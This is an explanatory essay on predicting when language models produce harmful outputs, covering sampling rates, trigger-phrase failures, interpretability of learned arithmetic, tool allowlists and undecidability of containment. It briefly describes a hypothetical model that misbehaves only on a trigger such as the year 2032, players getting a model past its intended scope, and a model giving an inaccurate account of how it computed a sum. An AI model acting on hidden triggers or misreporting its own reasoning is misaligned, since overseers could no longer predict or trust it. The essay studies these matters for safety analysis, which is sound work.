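# Predicting when a language model will produce harmful or catastrophic outputs, and what limited understanding implies for confidence in its safety

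## What it means to predict a language model's harmful outputs

A large language model (LLM) is a computer program that takes in text and computes what text is likely to follow. Chat assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude run on LLMs, as do AI agents, which are programs that carry out tasks on a computer with little supervision. Most of what these models produce is harmless or useful, but some is harmful. Anyone deciding whether to release or use a model would like to know beforehand when it will produce harmful output and how bad the harm will be. People who disagree about whether this is possible often mean different things by "harmful output" and "predict".

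### How a model produces its output

A language model reads and writes text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Its context is all the text it receives before it produces its next output, including the developer's instructions, the conversation so far, and the results of any searches or commands. From the context, the model computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary. After "The capital of France is", the token "Paris" might get 0.95, with tens of thousands of other tokens sharing the remainder. The software picks one token at random according to these probabilities, adds it to the context, and repeats the process for the next token. Developers can remove the randomness by always taking the most probable token or by fixing the seed of the random number generator, but products commonly leave it in, so the same question can get different answers.

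Training produces the rules by which a language model turns a context into probabilities. The developer runs the model over a vast body of human writing and gradually adjusts billions of numbers inside it so that it gives more probability to the token that came next. A later phase, post-training, adjusts the numbers again to favour helpful replies and discourage harmful ones. The security researcher Thomas Dullien explains in his blog post *A non-anthropomorphized view of LLMs* (ADD / XOR / ROL, 2025) that developers cannot specify mathematically which sequences of words they want to avoid, so they use examples and counterexamples to make the unwanted sequences less probable. The model therefore has no line of code that forbids instructions for making nerve gas, only a tendency learned from the examples, and developers have to find out whether that tendency extends to contexts unlike those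 examples.

The model outputs only text, but that text can lead to actions when a developer connects the model to other software. The context then includes a list of tools (such as a web search, an email account, or a command line) and the format for calling each one. A program checks the output, executes any passage that matches the format, and adds the result to the context for the next round. Dullien calls this a "randomized sequence generator fed into your shell" (a shell is a program that lets a user give a computer commands). The model generates a poem about deleting a database and a command that deletes one by the same process, but the connected software executes only the command.

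### Four outcomes

The mildest outcome people worry about is harmful text, such as a workable recipe for chlorine gas, which does damage only if someone uses it. A model may also endorse an extreme action, meaning one that would kill, coerce or disempower people, or cause irreversible damage. A model endorses an action here if its output approves or recommends it, whether or not the model has beliefs. A model may also pursue an extreme action through tools, by issuing commands that would advance it if the software carried them out. The most severe outcome is an actual catastrophe, in which harm occurs on a very large scale. *Model evaluation for extreme risks* (Shevlane, Farquhar and colleagues, 2023) suggests tens of thousands of lives lost, or hundreds of billions of dollars of damage, as a measure of that scale.

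Evidence about whether a model will write harmful text, take harmful actions or contribute to a catastrophe is often poor evidence about the other two. A model that recommends a massacre in a philosophical hypothetical may never issue a harmful command when it has tools, and a model may issue a ruinous command during routine work without writing anything that approves of harm. A model that tends to act harmfully may also be unable to cause a catastrophe. Shevlane and colleagues distinguish a model's capability to cause extreme harm from its propensity, which is what it tends to do when it is able to do several things, and they point out that even well-resourced terrorist groups determined to cause such harm often fail. Permissions, monitoring and luck can also prevent a catastrophe. But a catastrophe doesn't require the model to have tools, since a person can act on harmful text. A "catastrophic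 output" is therefore a text or tool call that leads to harm on a very large scale, or would do so if acted on.

The mildest harms are the easiest to measure. Researchers can generate harmful text thousands of times in a laboratory and count it, but they cannot do the same with catastrophes.

### Four kinds of prediction

"Predicting" the harmful behaviour of a model can mean any of the following.

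1. Single-case prediction: saying whether a model will behave harmfully in one given context.
2. Rate forecast: saying how often a behaviour will occur over a stated population of contexts.
3. Characterisation: giving a usable description of the contexts in which the behaviour occurs, correct for contexts not yet tried.
4. Worst-case guarantee: justifying the claim that the behaviour occurs in no permitted context.

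Language models sample their outputs at random, so a prediction about a single case is usually a probability. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, define the elicitation probability as the chance that one output sampled for a fixed context shows a given behaviour. The obvious way to estimate it is to sample many replies to the same prompt. Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, gave five small open models 313 plainly harmful requests, with no trick wording, and sampled 10,000 replies to each request. When they took only the reply built from the most probable tokens, Llama-3.1-8B answered 1.6% of the requests harmfully. Over 10,000 samples, it gave at least one harmful reply to 74.0% of them. For Olmo-3-7B, the figures were 0.3% and 17.9%.

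These figures may be too high, because another model judged the replies. A judge that wrongly flagged one harmless reply in 10,000 would by itself put about 63% of the requests in the "at least one" column. The low figure for Olmo suggests that the judge makes such errors less often than that, at least with Olmo's replies. If so, a request that a model refuses in a single trial may still have an elicitation probability above zero, and one refusal is weak evidence that the model will always refuse.

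A forecast of how often a model will produce harmful outputs needs to specify a population of prompts, which people often leave out. Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues (2026) insist in *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* that a failure probability describes a model together with a stated distribution of prompts. The same model will have a different rate among pupils doing homework than among people trying to break it. The contexts of actual use are the population that matters most, but nobody knows them in full before release because users find applications that the developer did not foresee.

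Characterisation is also a separate task. Developers employ red teams, people or programs that search for contexts in which a model fails. A good red team produces a long list of these contexts, but the list does not cover untried contexts unless someone finds what its entries have in common. As Eshra and colleagues observe, it also does not show how often the model fails, because the red team deliberately searched where failures were common.

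A worst-case guarantee is the most demanding kind of prediction. A single counterexample disproves it, and successful trials can establish it only if they cover every permitted context. An operator can reduce the number of contexts the guarantee has to cover by blocking some of them.

### Two models with the same failure rate

Two hypothetical models, Dice and Password, show how much these tasks can differ. Each output from Dice has a one-in-a-million chance of being harmful, regardless of the context. Password produces a harmful output whenever its context contains a certain phrase, and only then. That phrase occurs in one context in a million.

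Dice and Password produce harmful outputs at the same rate in ordinary use. If a million contexts are drawn independently and one output is sampled for each, either model will produce one harmful output on average. For both, the chance of at least one is 1 − (1 − 0.000001)^1,000,000, or about 63%. A tester who only counts failures therefore cannot tell them apart. Jones and colleagues call the chance of at least one failure over a given number of queries the aggregate risk, and it is the same for both models. The models differ in behaviour frequency, the share of queries whose elicitation probability exceeds some threshold. With the threshold at one half, that share is zero for Dice and one in a million for Password.

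A tester can tell Password from Dice by rerunning a context that produced a failure. Password fails again at once, so the tester can cut the context down piece by piece until only the phrase is left. The phrase is a characterisation of Password's failures. Once it is known, single-case prediction is certain, and an operator who blocks the phrase has a worst-case guarantee. Dice takes about another million attempts to fail again, whatever the tester cuts from the context, so there are no conditions to list. The best single-case prediction for Dice is always "one in a million", and filtering contexts doesn't help. The operator can only check the outputs or use the model less.

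Password is not necessarily safer than Dice. Dice's rate of harmful outputs stays the same whatever people ask it, but Password's depends entirely on how common the phrase is. If the phrase turns up in a popular document template, or an attacker discovers it, a forecast made the week before will no longer hold. The conditions that trigger harmful outputs could in principle be listed, but that helps only if someone has listed them. This is the danger of distribution shift, a difference between the contexts used in testing and those in deployment. *Low probability estimation* (Hilton, 2025) gives the example of a model that behaves normally until it detects that the year is 2032.

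Real models seem to lie somewhere between Dice, for which context doesn't matter, and a model that produces harmful outputs only in response to a single phrase. Angell and colleagues found that innocent rewordings of a request could shift the probability of a harmful reply by several orders of magnitude, so context matters a great deal for real models. But their result doesn't suggest that the contexts that make harmful replies likely share a single phrase or fit a description short enough to be useful.

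### Dullien's sum, and a reply

Dullien proposes that safety for language models should mean being able to quantify and bound the probability that a model generates undesirable sequences. For one sequence the calculation is easy. The probability of an output is the probability of its first token given the context, times that of its second token given the context and the first, and so on to the end, and the model computes all these numbers anyway. What one would like is the sum over every undesirable sequence, weighted by how often each context arises:

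rate = Σ_c D(c) Σ_{x ∈ H} P(x | c)

Here D(c) is the share of use that context c makes up, H is the set of undesirable outputs, and P(x | c) is the probability of output x in context c. If we knew this sum, we could state that the model will generate an undesirable sequence once in every N runs. Dullien writes that we can't currently do this.

The sum is far too long to compute, since a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens gives 10^500 possible outputs of 100 tokens for each context. Nobody can write down H either, because people can define "undesirable" only by example. Researchers have since made some progress by sampling outputs instead of summing over all of them. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues) describes how OpenAI takes de-identified conversations from an earlier model and regenerates the next reply with a new one. The resulting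 estimates apply to conversations like those replayed, and to the undesired behaviour that the test detects.

Even a perfect value of N would forecast only a rate. It would be the same for Dice and Password, and it would change with D. Dullien himself remarks that for any undesirable output of moderate length, one can choose the context that makes it most probable. A low average rate does not address this worst-case concern.

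His broader objection is to words like "values" and "goals", which he thinks muddle a mathematical problem about a function that generates sequences. Sean Goedecke, in *Why we should anthropomorphize LLMs*, accepts that a model is such a function but defends the human terms. A base model, trained only on raw text, may continue a question with more questions. Post-training narrows its output to the sort of text that one personality might write, consistently enough that users can tell one assistant from another. Calling OpenAI's 4o more obsequious than its o3 therefore describes a real difference concisely. Goedecke also gives a moral reason, that people should err towards empathy with things that resemble them, but it has no bearing on prediction.

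Both men have a point about prediction. "Obsequious" is a rough description of a model, but it helps people guess correctly how the model will behave in new conversations, which a human reader can't do from a table of token probabilities. But the word summarises typical behaviour, so it helps least with the one-in-a-million outputs that Dullien's sum is meant to catch.

### Predictable averages and unpredictable particulars

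*Predictability and Surprise in Large Generative Models* (Ganguli, Hernandez and colleagues, 2022), a paper from the AI company Anthropic, had already drawn attention to the contrast between the average and the particular. The largest models then had a few hundred billion parameters (the adjustable numbers set in training). A model's loss measures how badly it predicts the next token, averaged over a broad range of text. Loss falls so smoothly as developers increase model size, data and computing power together that they could calculate a larger model's loss in advance.

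A language model's performance on one task can change abruptly as the model gets larger, even while its average performance changes smoothly, because one task is a tiny part of everything the model does. Versions of GPT-3 with fewer than 6 billion parameters got three-digit additions right less than 1% of the time, but the version with 13 billion got 8% right, and the version with 175 billion got 80% right. Ganguli and colleagues compare this to weather, where a single day is harder to forecast than a season.

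Those surprises concerned models that did not exist yet, but finished models have also produced surprises. The makers of the game AI Dungeon adapted GPT-3 for fantasy role-play, but players found inputs that got it to discuss any subject. An assistant that the researchers tested, when asked to say something offensive, listed offences by other AI systems and invented some of the details. The average toxicity of generated text, however, rose smoothly with model size, which suggests that the rate of harmful outputs can be predictable even when a single output is not.

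The models of 2022 are long obsolete, but newer models are still hard to predict. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a review by more than 100 experts, describes how models behave as "often difficult to predict, even for developers", as quoted in Computer Weekly.

### Explaining an output afterwards

Explaining a harmful output after the event is much easier than predicting it, because a wrong explanation can fit a single case perfectly. Suppose that Password fails on a context about swimming-pool chemicals. An investigator who reads the transcript may well conclude, wrongly, that the chemistry triggered the failure. Running another thousand chemistry contexts would reveal the error. The same error is even more tempting with Dice, which fails by chance, because every context has some feature to blame.

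Even a complete explanation of one harmful output may not predict any others. If engineers have logged the random seed, they can replay the output and record every multiplication that led to it. But they would still have to run the model again to find out what it does in a context that differs by one word. To turn an explanation into a prediction, an investigator has to say which untried contexts will produce the failure and which will not, and then run the model on both kinds.

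## Why a multiplication algorithm can be predicted

People can correctly predict that schoolbook multiplication will give the right answer even for numbers nobody has tried. To multiply 23 by 47, a pupil works out 3 × 47 = 141 and 20 × 47 = 940, and adds the two to get 1081. There are infinitely many other pairs of numbers, but a short proof justifies confidence that the method works for all of them. Nobody has a comparable proof that a language model will never produce harmful output.

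### A proof that covers every pair

The proof is easier to follow if the pupil works in columns. Number the digits of each factor from the right, starting at zero, so that 23 has a_0 = 3 and a_1 = 2, and 47 has b_0 = 7 and b_1 = 4. Column k collects the products of all pairs of digits whose positions add up to k:

s_k = Σ_{i+j=k} a_i b_j

The pupil adds the carry from the previous column to s_k, writes down the last digit of the total as c_k, and carries the rest as r_k. In symbols, s_k + r_{k−1} = c_k + 10 r_k, with no carry into column 0.

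| Column | Products | Total with carry | Digit written | Carry |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3 × 7 = 21 | 21 | 1 | 2 |
| 1 | 3 × 4 + 2 × 7 = 26 | 28 | 8 | 2 |
| 2 | 2 × 4 = 8 | 10 | 0 | 1 |

The last carry goes in front of the digits, which gives 1081.

The proof is by induction. It shows that a claim holds for the first column, and that if the claim holds for one column, it also holds for the next. The claim is that after column k, the number formed by the digits written so far, plus the carry times 10^(k+1), equals s_0 + 10 s_1 + … + 10^k s_k. After column 1 in the example, both sides equal 281, since 81 + 2 × 100 = 281 and 21 + 10 × 26 = 281.

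For column 0 the claim is c_0 + 10 r_0 = s_0, which holds because the pupil has split s_0 into its last digit, c_0, and the carry, r_0. Now suppose the claim holds after column k−1. In column k the pupil replaces the old carry, worth 10^k r_{k−1}, with a new digit and a new carry, worth 10^k c_k + 10^(k+1) r_k. The difference is 10^k s_k, so both sides of the claim grow by the same amount and it still holds. After the last column, the pupil has written a number equal to the sum of all the 10^k s_k. Multiplying out (a_0 + 10 a_1 + …)(b_0 + 10 b_1 + …), the product of the two factors, gives the same sum. The argument doesn't depend on the values of the digits or how many there are, so it covers every pair of whole numbers.

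The proof provides a worst-case guarantee that every output will have one property, correctness. Anyone who wants to know 7,193 × 8,846 still has to do the multiplication. A guarantee about harm would likewise establish that nothing a model writes will be harmful, without predicting what it will write.

### Specification, proof and narrow output

A multiplication algorithm is predictable for three reasons. First, its specification is exact. The output must equal a × b, so people can settle a disagreement about an answer by checking it. Second, there is a proof that the algorithm meets this specification. Third, the program can only output a number. If the proof contained a mistake, the program might print a wrong number, but it couldn't print a threat or send an email.

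A system can have one of these without the others. A chess program has a narrow output, since it can only make legal moves, but nobody can prove that each move is the best one. A language model that writes free text has none of the three where harm is concerned. "Harmful" has no exact definition, so there is no precise statement to prove. The output can be any text, including a command that other software will execute.

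In a footnote to *Normative Conflicts and Shallow AI Alignment*, the philosopher Raphaël Millière remarks that aligning a calculator with human values other than correctness would hardly be meaningful, and that failing to do so would pose no significant risk. In his view, alignment becomes a problem for systems whose behaviour has enough degrees of freedom to be steered towards a set of norms. A calculator's wrong answer can still kill if a nurse uses it to set a dose, but the harm then depends on what the nurse does with the number.

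### The Pentium division fault

The proof describes a procedure on paper, and someone still has to show that a machine carries it out. In 1994, Intel's Pentium processor was found to give wrong answers to some divisions. The chip used a fast form of long division, called SRT, that looks up each digit of the quotient in a table. According to *Core Technologies* (1995), a BYTE magazine article, the table had 2,048 cells, of which 1,066 contained values between −2 and 2. Five cells that should have held a 2 held a 0.

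BYTE reported Intel's explanation that a faulty script had dropped five entries while copying the table into the chip, and that nobody had checked the copy. Ken Shirriff, who examined the chip's circuitry thirty years later, disputes this in *Intel's $475 million error* (2024). He found 16 missing entries, five of which cause errors, and traced them to a mathematical mistake in the definition of the table. If he is right, checking the copy against the original table would not have revealed the error, because the original was already wrong.

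Random testing was unlikely to find the fault, because only about one in nine billion pairs of numbers the chip could divide gave an error larger than ordinary rounding. A billion random divisions would have had roughly a one in ten chance of finding one. Testing every cell the designers thought the chip could reach would also have missed the fault, because they wrongly believed it could not reach the missing cells. Thomas Nicely, a mathematics professor at Lynchburg College, came across the error while adding up the reciprocals of twin primes (primes that differ by two). People at Intel had also noticed it.

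The argument that followed was about how often the error would occur. Tom's Hardware's *30-year-old Pentium FDIV bug tracked down in the silicon* recounts that Intel claimed once in 27,000 years, while IBM claimed once in 24 days. The chip was the same, so the disagreement, a factor of about 400,000, must have been about which divisions people do and how often. The error rate depends heavily on the numbers being divided. If someone takes whole numbers below 100, subtracts a millionth from each, and divides one by another (4.999999 by 14.999999, say), about one division in 400 is wrong by at least one part in a million. Rounding inside a computer can easily produce such numbers.

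The conditions for the error, by contrast, can be described exactly. Edelman (1997) gave a new proof that a divisor can cause the error only if its binary digits in positions 5 to 10 are all ones. He also proved that for numbers between 1 and 2 the error is at most on the order of 0.00001. Only one divisor in 64 has those six ones, so a program could check for them before each division and use a slower, correct method when it found them. The chip failed again whenever someone repeated the division, and people could block the failure once they knew the pattern. Both are also true of Password, the hypothetical model that fails only on one phrase.

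Shirriff told Tom's Hardware that mathematicians had worked out the missing entries in the Pentium's division table in 1995 from the errors alone. They could find the pattern because they already knew how this type of division works. Division on the Pentium had an exact specification and a narrow output, but there was no sound proof that the chip met the specification. Despite the narrow output, Intel spent $475 million replacing the chips.

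### An interpreter is understood but does what it is told

A programming-language interpreter is a program that runs other programs. Suppose someone has proved, line by line, that a Python interpreter follows the definition of Python exactly. They would understand it far better than anyone understands a language model. The interpreter works correctly when it runs a user's program for calculating 23 × 47 and prints 1081, and it also works correctly when it runs a user's program that deletes every file in a folder.

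The interpreter has an exact specification and, in this example, a proof of correctness, but it can produce a wide range of outputs. The proof guarantees that it will do whatever the program requires, so one has to read the program to find out whether it will delete anything. No method can answer such questions for every possible program.

A language model resembles a Python interpreter in that its context largely determines what it does. Even a developer who understood all of the model's internal computations might be unable to predict what it would do with requests nobody had seen. The resemblance is loose, because no definition fixes what a model must do with a paragraph of English in the way that Python's definition fixes what each line of a program means. So besides facing a wide range of possible outputs, the developer has no proof of how the model will behave.

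### Multiplication without a written procedure

A neural network can learn to multiply from examples. Its specification is as exact as the schoolbook method's, and if it can output only digits, its range of possible outputs is just as narrow. It lacks only a proof that it meets that specification, so learned multiplication is useful for showing what such a proof contributes.

Language models did poorly at multiplication in early tests. Dziri, Lu and colleagues (2023) found in *Faith and Fate* that GPT-4 correctly multiplied two three-digit numbers 59% of the time, and that accuracy fell towards zero as the numbers grew longer. They then trained GPT-3 on about 1.8 million multiplication problems. It became almost perfect on new problems of the sizes in its training data but failed on larger ones, and including the full working in the training examples did not fix this. Of the correct answers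 to four-digit by two-digit problems, a size absent from the training data, 82.3% had at least one error in the working.

A network can get some digits of a product right without multiplying. The last digit of a product depends only on the last digits of the factors, and the first digit is strongly related to their first digits, so a network that learns these patterns will often be partly correct. Someone who saw only these partial successes could easily conclude that the network had learned to multiply.

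Dziri and colleagues also explain the decline mathematically. If each step of a calculation fails independently with probability ε, the chance of completing n steps correctly is (1 − ε)^n. Multiplying two four-digit numbers takes 16 single-digit products, and with a 1% error rate all 16 will be right about 85% of the time. Two twenty-digit numbers need 400 products, which lowers the chance to about 2%. An informal experiment from the same year is consistent with this. In *ChatGPT (4) can do 3-digit multiplication*, a post on a statistics blog, Bob describes teaching GPT-4 the steps as one would teach a child. It correctly multiplied 423 by 567, but with two four-digit numbers it found the intermediate products and then failed to add all 16 of them. The formula depends on errors being independent and permanent, so it may not apply to a model that checks and corrects its work.

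These error rates are from 2023 models and don't show how 2026 models perform. The difference between scoring well and having a guarantee still applies, and it is clearest in a network that scored perfectly.

### A network with a perfect score

Bai, Pres and colleagues (2025), in *Why Can't Transformers Learn Multiplication?*, trained two small two-layer transformers, the type of neural network behind today's language models, to multiply four-digit numbers. Both learned from the same 80,800 problems. The first network's training examples contained only problems and answers. It got fewer than 1% of the products right, although about 81% of the individual digits were correct, and a twelve-layer network did no better. The second network's examples also included the intermediate steps, which the researchers gradually removed until only the problem and answer remained. This network got all 1,000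 test problems right.

The researchers then worked out part of how the successful network did this. A transformer's attention mechanism brings information from earlier tokens to later ones. In this network's first layer, attention picks out pairs of digits and stores information about their products at various positions in the text. Attention in the second layer then collects the products needed for a given column. The researchers could estimate the column totals (the 21, 28 and 10 in the table above) much more accurately from this network's internal state than from that of the network that failed.

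The researchers tested this explanation by training a two-layer network to predict the column totals as an extra task. Its examples contained no worked steps, yet it multiplied with 99% accuracy. This is good evidence that the missing totals had been the obstacle, because the researchers had used the explanation to predict which change would help.

Bai and colleagues describe their account of the successful network as partial, and it doesn't prove that the network is always right. There are 81 million pairs of four-digit numbers. If a network failed on 0.3% of them, or 243,000 pairs, a test of 1,000 random pairs would still find no failures about one time in twenty. An engineer could remove this doubt without understanding the network by running it on all 81 million pairs and always taking the most probable digit. That is practical for such a small network and would give a worst-case guarantee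 for four-digit numbers. But two twenty-digit numbers can form about 8 × 10^39 pairs, and a language model could receive far more contexts than that, so exhaustive testing can't replace a proof in either case.

*Why Can't Transformers Learn Multiplication?* attributes transformers' failure at multiplication to how they learn, since each digit of a product depends on many distant digits in the text. *On the Mirage of Long-Range Dependency, with an Application to Integer Multiplication* (2026) argues that the distance comes from writing the numbers in a single line. Arranging the products of digits in a two-dimensional grid means each step needs only nearby information, and a network with 321 parameters is enough. The paper recommends starting from what multiplication requires and designing the network to fit. This is sensible for multiplication because mathematicians worked out its structure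 long ago, but nobody has a comparable account of harmless conversation.

Bai and colleagues note that some recent proprietary models that multiply correctly may be using tools to do so. If a model passes 23 and 47 to a calculator program, the result is as dependable as that program. It is still uncertain whether the model will call the calculator, give it the right numbers and copy the answer correctly.

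### Many small rules

General-purpose language models also learn arithmetic as a by-product of learning to predict text, and their methods look little like those taught in school. Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues (2024), in *Arithmetic Without Algorithms*, examined four open models, including Llama-3-8B, as they completed prompts such as "226 − 68 =". They found many neurons (single units inside the network) that each respond to a simple pattern, rather than a general procedure for subtraction. One neuron, for example, is active when the result is between 150 and 180. Each neuron slightly raises the probability of answers that fit its pattern, and 158 becomes the most probable answer because many neurons raise its probability at once.

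The evidence for this "bag of heuristics" is fairly strong. Of the 3,200 most important neurons for each arithmetic operation, 91% matched a pattern the researchers had defined. Accuracy was about 95% before they switched off the neurons for one pattern. It then fell by an average of 29 percentage points on problems that fitted the pattern, and by less on other problems.

However, the account explains right answers much better than it predicts wrong ones. The researchers report that the parts of the model they singled out account for 96% of its performance, but they measured this on problems the model had answered correctly. They also compared 50 correct answers with 50 incorrect ones. Slightly more neurons responded to the problems the model got wrong, although the researchers had suspected that too few did. Taken together, those neurons gave slightly less support to the correct answer.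 This difference held only on average, so it does not give a rule for predicting which problems the model will get wrong, whereas for the Pentium, six binary digits were enough to rule out errors for most divisors.

Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) describes similar findings for addition in Claude 3.5 Haiku. When the model adds 36 and 59, one path through the network estimates that the total is near 92, while another uses the 6 and the 9 to determine that it ends in 5. Together they give 95. When the researchers asked the model how it got the answer, it replied that it had added the ones, carried the 1 and added the tens. Anthropic suggests that the model learned to explain arithmetic from explanations people had written, but developed its own way of adding during training.

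Somebody who believed the model's explanation would mispredict its errors. A pupil who forgets to carry gets an answer that is ten too low, and only in sums that need a carry. A method that combines a rough estimate with a last digit should fail when the estimate is too far off, and the answer could then be ten too high or ten too low, even in a sum with no carry.

The mechanism also turned up in unexpected places. The technical account in Anthropic's Transformer Circuits Thread describes how the component that adds numbers ending in 6 and 9 is also active in tables of astronomical measurements and in academic references. In one reference to volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*, it helps to produce the year 1995, because the year before the journal's founding ended in a 9. When the researchers replaced it with the component for two numbers ending in 9, the predicted year changed to 1998, as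 they had expected. But someone who had studied the component only on sums would have left journal references off a list of the contexts in which it matters. Anthropic cautions that its method captures only a fraction of the computation even for short prompts, and that a person needs several hours to analyse a prompt of a few dozen words.

### Determinism and size

The absence of chance does not explain why we can predict a multiplication algorithm's results. Removing the randomness from a language model does not help us predict what it will do in a new context, and some procedures that use chance come with firm guarantees. For example, randomised quicksort, a common method for sorting a list, makes random choices, but we can prove that the list always ends up in order.

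Small size does not explain why a multiplication algorithm can be predicted either. An interpreter for a very simple language fits on a page, yet it can run programs whose behaviour nobody can foresee. The two-layer networks were tiny by current standards, but it took a team of researchers to explain part of what one of them did. Determinism helps an investigator by making failures repeatable, and small size helps by leaving less to examine, but neither provides a specification, a proof or a narrow output.

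### Partial specifications

One could object that the comparison with multiplication is unfair because mathematicians have specified multiplication exactly, while nobody can define "harmful" exactly. If we required a proof of safety, no system that holds open-ended conversations could meet the standard, and neither could a doctor or a lawyer.

Harm as a whole has no exact definition, but some harms, and some of the steps that lead to harm, do, and ordinary software around the model can rule these out. Suppose a company uses a language model to sort customers' emails into "billing", "delivery", "complaint" and "other". A few lines of code can compare the model's output with these four words and replace anything else with "other". Anyone who reads the code can see that the result will be one of the four for every email, even if the model were Password or an attacker had trained it. The software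 can also enforce the format earlier, as the model generates each token, by excluding any token that would break it.

The same approach works for actions. A model acts only through the program that executes its tool calls, and that program can accept only certain actions, such as reading files in one folder, drafting replies and making payments of up to 100 euros. If it refuses everything else, the model cannot delete a file through it in any context. The operator has this worst-case guarantee even without being able to predict any of the model's outputs. The guarantee is a property of the whole system, and it lasts only as long as the surrounding software stays in place.

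It also covers only what somebody thought to specify. The email sorter may file a report of a gas leak under "billing" and still satisfy the format. Two permitted actions that are harmless separately may cause harm together, as when an agent reads a confidential file and then sends an email. The operator also has to be right about what each permitted tool can do. The Pentium's designers were wrong about which cells of a table their chip could reach, and an operator may likewise fail to notice that a permitted tool can delete files.

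The more freedom a product needs, the less a partial specification can do to prevent harm. A model that can output only four labels has little room to do harm, but it is also a very limited assistant. A chatbot that answers medical questions has to write sentences, and a format check cannot distinguish a correct dose from a fatal one. A coding agent's most useful tool is often the one that runs programs. If the operator adds it to the list of permitted tools, the list no longer excludes much unless other software restricts what those programs can do.

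## What theory says about listing the conditions for harm

An operator who can't restrict what a model writes might instead try to describe the contexts in which it causes harm, and block those. Several sound theorems appear to rule out such a description, but each relies on assumptions that only partly fit a language model, and people often quote the conclusions without the assumptions.

### Counting the contexts

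A language model accepts only so many tokens at once (its context window), so the number of possible contexts is finite. *Large Language Models as Markov Chains* (Zekri, Odonnat and colleagues, 2024) treats a model with T possible tokens and a window of K tokens as a Markov chain, a system that jumps between states with fixed probabilities. The chain has about T^K states, roughly one for each context. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, there are 100,000^1,000 = 10^5000 contexts of 1,000 tokens. In principle, someone could write the model's entire behaviour in a table with one row per context and, given a definition of harm, find every context in which harm is likely.

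This table is too large for anyone to ever write. If each of the roughly 10^80 atoms in the observable universe tested 10^20 contexts a second for 10^18 seconds, more than twice the age of the universe, they would test 10^118 contexts in total. Excluding meaningless contexts doesn't shrink the table enough. *Memory as a Markov Matrix* (2026) estimates the number of meaningful contexts as T × b^(K−1), where b is the number of tokens that can sensibly come next. If b is 10, 10^1004 contexts remain, and attackers can also use the meaningless ones.

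But a characterisation can cover contexts without listing them. For Password, the hypothetical model that fails on one phrase, the phrase alone picks out an astronomical number of contexts. Any model's own file, together with the instruction to run it and judge the output, is in a sense a complete description of that model's failures. For a model with 100 billion parameters of 16 bits each, the file takes up 200 gigabytes, which is tiny compared with the table. It is no use for prediction, though, because it gives an answer about a context only when someone runs the model on that context. The operator needs a much shorter description that a person or a filter can apply, and counting contexts doesn't show whether such a description exists.

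### No general test for harmful programs

In the 1930s Alan Turing proved that no program can tell, for every program and every input, whether the program will eventually stop. Suppose such a tester existed. One could then write a program, Contrary, that reads the text of a program and uses the tester to check whether that program stops when given its own text. Contrary runs forever if the result is yes and stops if it is no, so the tester would be wrong about what Contrary does when given its own text.

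Henry Gordon Rice extended this in the 1950s to every property of what programs do, provided that some programs have the property and others lack it. The proof turns a tester for the property into a tester for stopping:

1. Assume that a program that runs forever and does nothing lacks the property. (If it has the property, test for the opposite one.)
2. Pick some program B that has the property.
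3. Given any program A and input I, write a new program that first runs A on I and then behaves exactly like B.
4. If A stops, the new program has the property. If A never stops, the new program never gets as far as B, so it lacks the property.

A tester for the property would therefore reveal whether A stops, which Turing showed to be impossible in general.

*Superintelligence cannot be contained* (Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues, 2016; published in a journal in 2021) applies this construction to harm. Program B is a routine called HarmHumans(), and the paper assumes that A runs in isolation and can't hurt anyone. The combined program does harm if and only if A stops, so no program can decide correctly, for every program and input, whether harm will follow. The paper assumes that a superintelligence could simulate any other program and would take the state of the world as its input, and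 concludes that nobody can compute how to contain one.

The theorem applies only to a tester that always answers and is never wrong. A cautious tester could approve the programs it can prove harmless and reject the rest, including many harmless ones. Compilers for many programming languages work this way when they reject code that might mix up numbers and text.

Rice's theorem also doesn't rule out a proof about one particular program. No general method can determine, for every program, whether it multiplies correctly, but a short induction proves that schoolbook multiplication does. A yes-or-no question about a single program can't be undecidable in Turing's sense, because either a program that always prints "yes" or one that always prints "no" gives the right answer, even if we don't know which.

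Alfonseca and colleagues acknowledge that engineers verify restricted programs, for example in train scheduling, but they think a superintelligence restricted like this couldn't help with problems such as epidemics and climate change. This judgement about usefulness doesn't follow from the theorem. Melo, Máximo and colleagues (2024), in *On the Undecidability of Artificial Intelligence Alignment*, accept the theorem but are more hopeful. They point out that infinitely many provably aligned systems can be built from a finite set of operations already proved to be aligned, so they want developers to design the guarantee in from the start. A developer who trains a language model and then looks for a guarantee works in the opposite order.

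### One model with a limited window

Rice's theorem doesn't apply directly to a single language model that produces a limited number of tokens, because the model always stops. With a fixed random seed, anyone can run the model on a given context to check whether it issues a command to delete files, without executing the command. The theorem becomes relevant when other software runs the model in a loop and manages a history too long for the context window.

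*Position* (Cui, Wei and He, 2026) compares ways of managing this history. In each case the model has a fixed window and fixed numerical precision. The table adds what standard results in computability theory imply about predicting whether a system will ever issue the delete command, assuming its input can be any length.

| How the software handles a long history | Computing power | Prediction for one input | Guarantee for all inputs |
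|---|---|---|---|
| Replaces old text with a short summary | A fixed amount of memory | Possible in principle | Possible in principle |
| Slides the window along the text and adds each new token at the end | Memory proportional to the input | Possible in principle | No general method |
| Lets the model read and write an external memory, or run code | Any program | No general method | No general method |

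The same model can appear in all three rows. Cui and colleagues point out that a system with a tool for running Python can compute anything computable, however weak the model is. *On the Turing Completeness of Transformers and Agents* (Qiao, Yu and colleagues, 2026) proves that a single transformer with finite precision cannot do arithmetic on inputs of every length, even if it writes out its working, but that an agent with a loop, a memory and simple tools can carry out any computation. So a developer who has established something about a chatbot has to establish it again when the same model becomes an agent.

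Real computers have limited memory, so even the third row is an exaggeration. An agent with a one-terabyte disk has a finite number of possible states, about 2^(8 trillion) for the disk alone. Gumbau Mezquita (2026), in *The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic*, accepts that checking one fixed finite system is possible in principle. In the worst case this is PSPACE-hard, meaning at least as hard as any problem solvable with a moderate amount of memory and unlimited time. He replies to Melo and colleagues that this helps with only one system at a time. No algorithm can certify a property across all finite systems, or determine in general whether a system that rewrites its own code will remain safe.

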